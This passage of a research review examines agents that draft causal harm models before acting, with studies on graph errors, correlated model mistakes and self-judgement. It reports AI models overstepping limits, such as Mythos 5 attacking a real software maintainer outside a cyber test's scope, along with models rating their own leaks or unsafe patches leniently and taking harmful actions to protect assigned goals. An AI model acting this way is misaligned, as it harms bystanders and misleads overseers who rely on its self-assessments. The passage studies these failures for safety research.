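An agent can notice a tie, but it has no warning when a flawed graph produces a single unsafe choice. With 1% of the data, MMPC's models made 280 unsafe recommendations, and 255 of them were single choices with no tie. Avilés and colleagues concentrate on graphs where the outcome is disconnected, but those can't explain these cases, because a model in which the action has no effect on the outcome can't rank one action above another. The graphs behind these choices probably contained some route from the action to the collision but lacked other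 important causes.

Unrestricted hill climbing, by contrast, produced graphs with implausible arrows, such as ones from the collision to the positions of other vehicles. In a follow-up on 78 cases, it always placed the collision in the middle of the graph instead of at the end. Yet it never recommended an unsafe action, because the arrows that carried the effect of the action were good enough. A grader counting wrong arrows would have marked these graphs down for errors that did not affect safety.

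The follow-up also suggests that the position of the collision variable doesn't explain every tie between actions. When the researchers limited the statistical tests PC-Stable could use, all six actions tied in all 78 cases, although the collision variable pointed to the action in only 45 to 47 of them.

The experiment can't measure overcaution, because the car's only aim was to minimise the chance of a crash, and it never had to weigh that chance against making progress. The researchers also copied each collision case 2,500 times so that the algorithms would have enough crashes to learn from, whereas an agent's own records would contain few disasters or none.

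### A planner that can refuse

Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested a planner that does have something to gain by acting. Madapathi, who works for the company ThinkingDBx, ran the study on seven randomly generated systems of 10 or 20 variables. The planner considers six actions, each of which sets a variable to a value, and simulates the next three steps for each. It rejects any action that would push a chosen "safety" variable past a limit, then takes the remaining action that does best on a separate goal. If it rejects all six, it defers. In a quarter of the test episodes no action was safe, so deferring was correct.

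The planner used one of several learned models to make its forecasts. One learned a causal graph and a separate equation for each variable, and the others predicted without a graph. Madapathi scored each model by the planner's violation rate, on a scale where 0 is the rate for a planner that uses the system's true equations and 1 is the rate for a planner that assumes its actions change nothing.

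On the 10-variable systems, the causal model scored 0.25 and the best alternative 0.31 (lower is better), a difference that could be chance. On the 20-variable systems, the scores were 0.41 and 0.53. The causal model's advantage was clearer when an action set two variables at once, which never happened in training. In that case, it scored 0.18 against 0.28 on the smaller systems. The planner reached its goal in 73% of episodes on the 10-variable systems, where the maximum possible was 75%, so it did not achieve this by refusing more often.

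The 20-variable systems give some idea of how much harm a few missing arrows do. The learned graphs lacked two to four of the 56 or 66 true arrows and had no spurious ones. Giving the model the true graph improved its score from 0.41 to 0.34, and Madapathi attributes the difference to the missed arrows. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only two such systems, and the model scored 0.33 when it received extra training data about what a different action would have done, even though its graphs had about as many wrong arrows as before.

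Each spurious arrow did much less damage than a missing one. A version of the model with no incentive to drop arrows ended up about 319 edits from the true graph, presumably almost all of them extra arrows, and scored 0.44. Three missing arrows did nearly as much damage as some 300 spurious ones, at least for actions that set one variable. This is probably because the model could learn from 10,000 recorded steps that most of the extra arrows had little effect. A language model that writes a harm model from general knowledge has no such data, and in Yamaoka and colleagues' experiment, language models had trouble giving false arrows a strength near zero.

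Even with the true graph, the planner failed to avoid about a quarter of the avoidable violations on the smaller systems and a third on the larger ones. Madapathi attributes this to noisy observations and imperfect equations. An agent's harm model could fail in the same way if it had the right arrows but poor estimates of how likely each effect was, or of whether a backup existed.

The choice of variables also mattered. A version of the causal model that invented its own internal variables was the worst planner on both sizes of system, with scores of 0.68 and 0.90. When the planner set a variable in the real system, the model changed an internal variable that didn't correspond to it. A harm model could have a similar fault if a node were labelled "clean up logs" but the command also deleted something else.

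Madapathi has withdrawn a claim, made in an earlier version of the study, that the causal model had 36 times fewer violations than one of the alternatives. The model had learned an empty graph in every run. One system had eight arrows, so an empty graph would have a structural Hamming distance of 8, the same score that had seemed to show the learned graph was accurate.

A planner with an empty graph could do so well because the original test covered only direct effects. Every action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, and a model doesn't need arrows to predict that a variable set to 2 will be 2. The alternative model failed mostly because the unsafe values lay outside its training range. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the model's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. An agent could similarly pass a safety test without knowing any of the longer causal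 paths that a harm model is supposed to reveal, if every dangerous command in the test were harmful in itself.

### Which errors data can repair

Other work with learned models supports the idea that missing and reversed arrows usually do more damage than spurious ones. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a method that uses a causal graph to estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Removing or reversing arrows made the method substantially worse, while adding false ones made little difference. On simulated genetic data, a score for finding the controlling genes fell from 79 to 51 as the share of reversed arrows in the main network rose from 25% to 75%. Corrupting the arrows among genes with no causal role did no harm, so the location of an error mattered as well as its type. These results are only indirect evidence about agents, because the method explains results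 and doesn't choose actions.

False arrows in a causal graph can stop a decision-maker who requires certainty from acting. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example in which the correct graph and the data together showed that an action's effect lay between 0.01 and 0.41, so it was certainly positive. With one false arrow in the graph, the range widened to between −0.23 and 0.59, and with two, to between −0.35 and 0.67. Both ranges still contained the correct one, so the false arrows made the conclusion less precise but not false. But someone who acts only if the effect is sure to be positive would have acted with the correct graph and refused with either of the others.

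If the direction of an arrow is uncertain, marking it "unknown" may be better than guessing. *Use What You Know* (2026) reports on a model that estimates causal effects and accepts partial information about which variables affect which. Its performance dropped quickly as more of the stated directions were wrong, but only gradually as more of them were marked "unknown". An agent using Causal Influence Prompting cannot mark an arrow "unknown", but it can express doubt in the sentence that describes the arrow.

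A wrong graph can also make a decision-maker too confident. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Huang, Le and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that use a causal graph to choose a series of experiments. If the correct graph shows that an effect can't be estimated from existing data, a sound method starts with no firm expectation about that effect. With a wrong graph, the method can start with a biased expectation and too much confidence in it. When the researchers altered the graphs that the methods relied on, the ranking of the methods changed substantially.

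Errors in the graph do less harm when an agent gets repeated feedback. In *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models* (2022), an algorithm chose among interventions 5,000 times and saw the result each time. Its total loss was only slightly greater with a few wrong arrows in its graph than with a perfect graph. This is somewhat reassuring for an agent that does the same reversible job every day, but not for one about to delete the only copy of a database, which would discover its mistake only after the data was gone.

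### What good decisions reveal about a model

If errors in a causal model lead to bad decisions, consistently good decisions might be evidence of an accurate model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. Its results concern regret, the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. The losses in the table of drafts are regrets.

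Suppose an agent has zero regret in its usual environment and after any of a large family of changes to it, and knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all environments that meet their conditions, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the true causal graph and probabilities for everything that affects its utility. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction may miss some weak causal links.

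The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. The disk-space example falls outside the theorem, for a reason given below, but illustrates the idea. As we tell an agent with the correct model that a backup is increasingly likely to exist, it switches from compressing to deleting at a probability of about 0.978. An observer who knows the benefits and the cost of harm can calculate from this switching point that, without a backup, deletion adds 0.2 ÷ (20 × 0.0222) = 0.45 to the probability of losing the record. An agent with draft A deletes at every probability, which reveals the missing path.

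The example also shows why the agent has to do well under many changes. In a company where backups exist 99% of the time, deleting is the right choice, and the agent with draft A also deletes. Perfect behaviour in that one company would not show whether the agent knows how the record could be lost.

Richens and Everitt also proved a result in the opposite direction. If a causal model's probabilities are all nearly right, an agent can use it to find a policy whose regret grows at most in proportion to the errors. In the disk-space example, an agent that misjudges only the probability of harm from deletion can lose at most 20 times that error. Draft A puts the added probability at 0 when it is 0.09, so the limit is 1.8, and the actual loss is 1.6. The multiplier reflects how bad the harm is, so the same error can lead to a larger loss when the harm is worse.

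These theorems are weaker support for self-authored harm models than they may seem. They require the agent to cope with every change in a very large family, including arbitrary changes to variables it can't see. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. This assumption holds for a system that labels images, because the label doesn't alter the picture, but not for an agent that deletes logs, because deleting them does harm by changing what is on the disk. Richens and Everitt say this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the results to extend to such cases.

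Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved an extension to agents whose actions change their environment. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, lists the method's assumptions. The observer must already know all the variables and the utility function, and be able to ask for the agent's best policy under every change. The observer must also know the immediate effects of the agent's decision, their probabilities, and their other direct causes. In the disk-space graph, these assumptions cover every arrow, including the one missing from draft A, and leave only the probability that a backup exists to be discovered. The extension is therefore most informative about causes further from the action, and it can't show that an agent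 understands the direct results of its own commands.

The theorems also concern knowledge implicit in an agent's choices, not a graph that it writes. An agent could choose well and still draw a poor graph, perhaps because it responds to a danger on the screen that it left out of the graph. *General agents contain world models* (2025) also proves that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without learning how its actions change the environment. Good performance on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can predict delayed harm.

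In practice, an observer will see an agent in only a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt worked out what such observations can predict about the agent's actions in a changed environment, if the observer assumes only that the agent is competent. The observations can rule out some actions, but in general they don't determine which of the remaining actions the agent will take. For example, if an agent worked carefully for months at a company with reliable backups, its behaviour would be compatible with several harm models, and some of those would lead it to delete the logs on the day the backup failed.

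## When the author of the harm model is also the actor

A wrong arrow in a harm model does the same damage whoever drew it, but an agent that drew it is less likely to notice the mistake, because its plan and its diagram come from the same knowledge. Experiments with language models also suggest that an agent may judge its own actions leniently, and that it may describe a danger correctly and then cause it anyway.

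### Hazards that both overlook

An agent with a harm model has two chances to notice a hazard, once in the diagram and once while planning. If the planner overlooks it with probability p₁ and the harm model with probability p₂, the chance that both do is

P(both overlook it) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each overlooks the hazard 10% of the time. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both overlook it with probability 0.01. At a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 0.055, and if the errors always coincide it is 0.10, so the harm model catches nothing that the planner would have missed.

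*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models that accept the same false claim. Fifteen open-weight models from five families judged the same statements, and the errors in their text answers had a correlation of about 0.25. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. With one type of probe, the errors had a correlation of 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families.

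That reduction made little practical difference. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second type of probe, it was slightly higher for different families (8.9% against 8.4%). The effect is small because, by the formula, if the planner and harm model each miss 10% of hazards, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both miss only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using an author from the same family that misses only 5% lowers it to 2.9%.

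*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two closely related Llama models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. These correlations are between different models, and the correlation is probably higher when the same language model writes the harm model and acts on it.

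Asking more models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If the same holds for harm models, a majority vote will often miss a danger that at least one model identified.

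A shared error is hard to notice because the plan and the diagram agree. Gorbett and colleagues looked for contradictions by presenting each claim together with its opposite, since a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their text answers, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one model consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. An agent that firmly believes the logs contain nothing important would pass this check.

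### Leniency towards its own work

Language models often rate their own text highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did, and all eight showed this bias. The bias weakened slightly when the models were told who wrote each answer.

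A model can rank its own recommendation highly without favouritism. If it believes a certain drug is the right treatment, it will recommend that drug and then rank the recommendation highly for the same reason. For a harm model, this is as bad as favouritism, because an agent reviewing its own diagram would approve the mistakes it believes in.

Other experiments suggest that much of the apparent favouritism comes from judges' general uncertainty about hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated earlier studies with a new control, comparing how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

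Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having ten models choose story elements from a fixed list and then score one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the models preferred their own choices by 0.003 points, after the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Labelling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points, whether or not the label was true.

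In the most relevant experiments, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to rate code patches and computer actions, either in a new conversation or right after producing them. In a new conversation, a working patch had a 0.99 chance of scoring higher than a broken one. The chance fell to 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same response that produced it. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch if it had just written the patch itself. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself.

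The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when the action came from another model. A developer who tests an agent's judgement on recordings of other agents could therefore miss the bias. Letting the models reason more did not reliably reduce it.

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect, which seems to conflict with the result about labels. But the two findings may differ little. Khullar and colleagues count gaps of up to about half a point on a ten-point scale as close, and the average label effect in the story experiment was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

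An agent using Causal Influence Prompting writes its first diagram before it acts, so it has no action of its own to excuse. Revisions are more prone to self-justification because the agent makes them after acting. An agent that has just deleted logs might be less likely to add an arrow showing that the deletion did harm, particularly if it revises the diagram in the same conversation.

### Knowing about a harm and causing it

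Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested older models on 328 cases from ToolEmu. In one case, similar to the disk-cleaning example, the user's disk is nearly full and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The models recognised the danger more than 98% of the time when such cases were described in general terms, and 78% of the time on average when they saw the detailed record of a run. When they had to act, they acted safely in only 13% of cases.

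That last figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the cases, since in every one an agent had already done something risky. A model could also have scored perfectly on the two recognition tests by calling everything dangerous. But newer models have shown the same gap in a much more serious setting.

During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the maintainer of a real software project, who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

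Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When the researchers asked it separately, the model usually answered after about four additions that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

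Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in three. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it was also more suspicious that it was being tested. The evidence all comes from cybersecurity exercises, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary office work.

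A harm model might help with one part of this problem, because an agent that has to list harmful consequences before each action would at least have to consider them. The models considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. However, Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, in any of the models, favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

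If agents reason this way when they draw diagrams, their errors will tend to favor finishing the job. An agent might see a folder named "backup" and conclude that the audit record is safe. Mythos 5 also described the maintainer as simulated more often as its task went on, which is a reason to distrust late revisions that remove a danger more than those that add one.

A model's goal can also outweigh an accurate warning. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 dilemmas in which it could protect its goal only by doing harm. How important the model considered the goal and how severe it considered the harm together explained about 56% of the variation in its preferences, while severity alone explained about 30%. An agent could therefore correctly predict that deleting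 the logs would destroy the audit record and still delete them because it puts too much weight on finishing the job.

In the same study, the model's stated choice almost determined what it did next. It took the harmful action 98% of the time after the researchers inserted a harmful choice into the conversation, and 3% of the time after they inserted a refusal. The model had only two actions to choose from, so the link may be weaker in real work. Still, the result suggests that a harm model will have more influence if the agent must state a decision after reading it, because an agent can agree that an action is harmful without deciding against it.

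Given the same facts, the model also chose harm more often when it had to call a tool (74% of cases) than when it described its next action in a sentence (48%). A developer who judges an agent by what it says it will do may therefore underestimate the danger.

### Editing one arrow

To find out whether a diagram drives an agent's choice, a researcher can change one arrow, leave everything else alone and see whether the action changes. The disk-space graph is suitable for this. With the correct graph and the values used earlier, the agent should compress the logs. Each edit below then has a predictable effect on an agent that follows its diagram:

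- **Remove the arrow from the clean-up action to the lost record:** the agent should delete the logs.
- **Add an arrow from free space to harm:** the agent should decline to touch them.
- **Remove the arrow from the backup to the lost record:** the agent should still compress them, provided it can't check for a backup.

The last edit is a control. If the agent changes its action there too, it may be reacting to any change in the text. The researcher would need to run each version many times, because agents don't always repeat their choices. The runs should use a simulated disk, because one of the edits is meant to cause an unsafe deletion.

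An agent that keeps compressing after the first edit may be using other information that logs can contain audit records. That behaviour is safe, but it means that the diagram was not guiding the choice, and a person who corrected an arrow might have no more effect. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a change of action does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. The agent may follow whatever diagram it is given, but have drawn the first one to fit a choice it was already going to make.

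No published study appears to have done this with an agent's own harm model. The closest is *Breaking the Chain*, in which Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 open-weight models write a checklist or similar structure before giving an answer. The researchers used tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the structure, edited the structure, and asked the models to answer again. The table shows how often the answer matched the structure, averaged across the models.

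| Structure | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist for grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Yes-or-no questions for checking a claim | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Step-by-step trace of a program | 46% | 30% | 23% |
| Query about a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the drop from the first column to the last, which is about 20 points for three of the structures. Some of that drop is automatic, because the last column requires two matches instead of one. In the first two columns, the models followed an edited checklist almost as often as their own, and an edited query more often than their own. They were least faithful to program traces, where they could work out the answer from the code instead. The largest model's answers matched its own traces 74% of the time and the edited ones only 17%. A capable agent that can inspect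 the disk itself may likewise ignore its diagram.

The models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. If agents do the same, a reviewer who repairs a harm model will have less influence than an attacker who corrupts it. Most of the inconsistency disappeared when an external tool computed the answer from the structure.

The replays of the Mythos 5 incident were a similar test, but they edited facts instead of arrows. The edits changed the model's stated judgement but not its action. An agent can also act on something its explanation leaves out. In one medical question from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's mental state on arrival had one of the largest effects on GPT-4o's answer, but the model seldom mentioned it in its explanations.

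### What the actor knows

The agent doing the work often has information that an outside author lacks. It may have seen an hour ago that last night's backup failed, and it knows whether it plans to delete the original logs after compressing them. An outside author who receives only the user's instruction and a list of commands would have to guess at both. Giving that author the whole record of the run solves this but takes more compute, since a second model has to read it.

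The same model can work well in a separate role. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of each model criticise the agent's proposed actions, with the situation restated in general terms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then acted safely in 80% of cases, compared with 18% without help and 55% with a safety prompt. GPT-4o's rate rose from 9% to 72%. The models evidently had the necessary knowledge but did not use it while acting.

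A model's leniency toward its own actions does not rule out having it write the harm model either. Khullar and colleagues say that moving the record and the proposed action into a new conversation avoids the failures they found. The facts stay the same, but the action no longer appears as the model's own previous turn. Starting a new conversation takes more computation, because the system can't reuse what it computed for the earlier one. A cheaper model could also write the harm model, since GPT-4o mini's diagrams worked about as well as GPT-4o's on two of three benchmarks.

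The less an outside author's errors correlate with the agent's, the more hazards the author can miss before the result is worse than if the agent wrote its own harm model. Suppose an agent that writes its own model misses 10% of hazards as author and 10% as actor, with a correlation of 0.5, so that it misses 5.5% in both roles. If an outside model's errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the agent's, it can miss about 22% of hazards before the two together miss more than 5.5%. With a correlation of 0.1, which a human expert might achieve, the outside author could miss about 40%. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which an author who knows less about the task would probably raise more often.

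## Checking a draft and limiting what it can authorise

Having a different author write the harm model removes some shared errors but leaves many others. A developer can look for the remaining errors before the agent acts and restrict what a draft can authorise. The table lists five checks in the order a developer might run them.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
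| Comparing several drafts | Arrows that appear in only some drafts | Omissions that the drafts share | A few more model calls |
| Checklist of ways harm can happen | Variables the draft never mentioned | Dangers that aren't on the list | A longer prompt |
| Tests against records | Arrows that conflict with the data | Hidden common causes, harms that have never happened | Records of every variable |
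| Expert review | Mistakes about local facts, such as where the backups are | Whatever the expert also overlooks | A person's time |
| Revision after each result | Wrong predictions about immediate effects | Harm that appears later | Another model call per action |

### Comparing drafts

Agreement between prompts or models is a better sign that an arrow is right than a model's stated confidence. But agreement is weak evidence that nothing is missing from the graph, since all 15 statin graphs omitted race.

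Repeatedly getting the same graph from one model is even weaker evidence that the graph is correct. In *CausalFusion*, Casadei, Bhaduri and colleagues ran three language models 20 times each on simulated data about an online shop. Amazon's Nova Premier drew 2.0 different graphs on average, yet its final graph was 18 edits from the correct one. Nova Pro was about as consistent, with 2.2 different graphs, and its final graph was two edits away.

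Voting between models helps less when they share errors. *Step-by-Step Causality* (2026) assumes that the models' errors are approximately independent, on the grounds that each model's errors about a pair of variables come from its own internal mechanisms. The correlated errors that Gorbett and colleagues measured cast doubt on this assumption.

The choice of what to vote on also matters when combining drafts. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), a small language model read a description of a situation, drew a causal graph and chose which variables to adjust for. Several choices could be right, so correct answers split the vote. On 12 hard descriptions, voting scored 0.31, while software that checked each answer against the graph from the same attempt scored 0.81. An agent could have a similar problem if one draft led it to compress the logs and another to copy them elsewhere,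 because both plans are safe but would split the vote. Comparing the drafts arrow by arrow avoids this, and software can then find which actions have a path to harm.

### Asking what is missing

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that engineers who run a HAZOP review apply standard guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each step of a process. The same words can prompt an agent. In the disk example, "more" suggests that the command might match recent logs as well as old ones. "Less" suggests that it might stop halfway and leave a damaged file. "Reverse" suggests that compression might use up space before it frees any, because many programs write the compressed copy before they delete the original. The six-node graph leaves out all three possibilities, any of which could matter on a real system.

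A second list can come from the omissions that experts and language models have made before:

- What else is stored in the place where the command acts?
- What would recovery depend on, and could the same event destroy that too?
- Which facts were true earlier in the job but may have changed?
- Who else uses the data, and when would they notice a loss?
- What harm will happen if the agent does nothing?

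The evidence for such lists is mixed. Tetteh and colleagues gave their hazard-analysis tool 21 specific principles, such as listing every combination of command and danger. The tool's mean safety score on 20 adversarial test cases rose from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. But when the tool analysed its own design, the version with no principles listed the most hazards specific to AI tools. Specific instructions may affect how carefully a model writes more than which hazards it finds. Nobody appears to have measured how many of a harm model's missing variables a checklist restores.

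A checklist that seems to require a danger under every heading can also lead the model to add spurious arrows. Letting the model answer "does not apply", with a reason, should reduce that risk.

### Testing a draft against records

If records exist, software can use them to test the independences that a causal graph implies. Casadei and colleagues built a loop that uses such tests. A language model drafts a graph, and software reports which implied independences the data contradict and which arrows seem unnecessary to explain the data. The software also checks whether the graph fits the data better than copies with the variable names shuffled. The model then revises the graph and outputs a confidence score. The loop ends after five rounds or when that score reaches 0.80.

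The table gives the structural Hamming distance from the reference graph before and after testing. One dataset came from Amazon's delivery stations and the other from the simulated shop.

| Model | Delivery stations: first draft / after tests | Online shop: first draft / after tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 / 6 | 8 / 7 |
| Nova Pro | 6 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Nova Premier | 11 / 17 | 5 / 18 |

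Compared with drafting alone, the loop improved Nova Pro's graphs, made almost no difference to Claude's, and made Nova Premier's much worse, although Casadei and colleagues conclude that it beats drafting alone. Nova Premier put more weight than the other models on passing the tests, and ended with confidence of 1.00 and 0.95. Under this stopping rule, an overconfident model can end its own review early.

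The delivery-station results are hard to interpret because the experts' reference graph is doubtful. Their list of effects gives seven arrows among eight variables, so a graph with no arrows would have been seven edits away. The list also has no arrow from package volume to station utilisation, although utilisation is defined as volume divided by capacity. One printed draft was three edits from the experts' graph, yet the data contradicted 68% of the independences that the draft implied. Some of Nova Premier's extra arrows may therefore be real.

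A graph that passes these tests can still be wrong, for example because nobody recorded a common cause. In the disk example, the careful administrators deleted logs only when a backup existed, so they lost the audit record 1% of the time whether they deleted or not. Draft A passes because it has no arrow between deletion and loss, which are independent in the administrators' data. The true graph does worse, because the software would report its arrow from deletion to loss as unnecessary.

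### Reviewing the arrows that could change the decision

An expert's time is expensive, so review should concentrate on errors that would change the action. A possible error is worth a question if

chance of the error × loss from acting on it > cost of asking

Suppose asking a question loses 0.1 on the scale used earlier. Acting on draft A loses 1.6, so the agent should ask whether deletion can destroy anything valuable if the chance that it can is above 0.1 ÷ 1.6, or about 6%. If losing the audit record were a loss of 200 instead of 20, acting on draft A would lose 17.8, and the agent should ask if the chance is above about 0.6%. When the agent can't check for a backup, it shouldn't ask about draft D's missing arrow, because it would compress the logs whatever the answer. The agent has to get the size of the possible loss from somewhere other than the draft, since draft A shows no loss at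 all.

The fault-tree experiments suggest that reviewers notice a doubtful arrow more easily than an absent one. Software can help by turning each absent path into a sentence that someone can dispute, such as "Deleting these logs cannot cause any loss that matters to the company." An administrator could look over draft A's four correct arrows and find nothing to object to, but might well think of the audit record after reading that sentence.

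According to Siddique, another reason for experts to write their own list of hazards before they see the model's is that people who spot a hazard the model missed tend to doubt themselves. He cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Those consultants weren't analysing hazards, so the effect may be larger or smaller for people who are.

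*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) cites a simulation in which adding an imperfect expert's judgement to the data worked better than using data alone, as long as the expert got the direction of at least two-thirds of the arrows right. This result covers only the direction of arrows, and an expert who is good at judging direction may still leave out a variable.

### Revising after each result

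Hahm and colleagues' revision prompt for Causal Influence Prompting also instructs the model not to change the diagram if the task appears complete. So if the last action was a deletion that freed enough space to finish the task, the agent never compares the result with the diagram's prediction.

*EvoSCM* (2026), a system for scientific experiments, uses a stricter routine. A language model maintains several competing causal models and derives a numerical prediction from each before an experiment. It favours experiments for which these predictions differ most. After revising a model, it checks the new version against every earlier result as well as the latest one.

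The true disk graph and draft A make the same predictions about compressing but different ones about deleting, so the informative experiment is to run a deletion on a copy of the system, with no backup. Under the figures used earlier, the record is lost in 46% of such trials, and five independent trials would all leave the record intact only 0.54⁵ = 4.6% of the time. Deletions on the live system, where a backup usually exists, would reveal much less.

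*Causal-aware Large Language Models* (2025) tests links in this way inside Crafter, a survival game. To check whether trees yield wood, the researchers place trees around the agent and have it chop one. Their stated rule is that no causal link exists if an outcome is equally likely after intervening on a variable and after observing it. Taken literally, this would reject every cause that has no confounder. The rule should compare acting with not acting, which seems to be what the researchers intended in the tree example.

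A test on a copied disk can show that the audit record disappears, but the part of the harm model that predicts what an auditor will do six months later still depends on somebody's knowledge.

### Guesses that cannot override the data

Some methods let an unreliable expert influence a causal graph without letting the expert decide which links to remove. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) starts from the PC algorithm, which removes links that fail statistical tests. With limited data, the order of the tests matters, because removing a false link early means fewer tests on neighbouring links and so fewer chances of removing a true link by mistake. The method therefore asks an expert, which may be a language model, to guess the graph, and first tests the links that the expert thinks are false. The guess changes the order of the tests, but a link is removed only if it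 fails one.

This gives three guarantees:

- With unlimited data, the method finds the right graph however bad the guesses are.
- With limited data, better guesses give a better chance of finding exactly the right set of links.
- If the guesses are right at least half the time, that chance is no worse on average than with a random order.

For a version that stays close to the PC algorithm, the last two hold only within each round of tests. For a redesigned version, they hold for the whole run, but compared with the same redesigned algorithm in random order, not with ordinary PC. In simulations, the redesigned version did best only when the guesses were at least 70% accurate. On Sachs, a real protein dataset, the redesigned version with guesses from Claude Opus 4.1 beat the alternatives by about 10 percentage points, but the model may have remembered the graph because Sachs is well known.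 When the guesses were worse than chance, F1 fell by about 8%.

Hiremath and colleagues' method protects against a bad guess by the expert, but it assumes that the data include every common cause and that every causal link shows up as a statistical dependence. The careful administrators' records break the second assumption. Deletion and loss are independent in those records, so the method would remove the link between the two even if the expert had guessed it correctly.

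In *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts*, Long, Piché and colleagues (2023) start with all the graphs that fit the data equally well and ask an expert, here a language model, only about arrows whose direction the data leave open. They assume the expert errs with a fixed probability on each arrow, and update the probability of each graph by Bayes' rule. The method keeps accepting directions while the probability that the true graph is still among the candidates stays at or above 1 − η, where η is the risk the user will tolerate.

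For example, three graphs fit the same data: the true chain from the clean-up action to free space to the finished job, the same chain reversed, and one in which free space causes the other two. Suppose an expert who is wrong 10% of the time gets both directions right.

| Graph | Chance of these two answers | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up → free space → task done | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.89 |
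| Clean-up ← free space → task done | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Clean-up ← free space ← task done | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

When η is 0.1, the method accepts the arrow from free space to the finished job, which has a probability of 0.99, but leaves the other arrow undecided because its probability of 0.89 is too low. When η is 0.15, it accepts both. But if the expert is actually wrong 30% of the time, the true chain's probability is only 0.49 ÷ 0.79 = 0.62, and the user has taken far more risk than intended.

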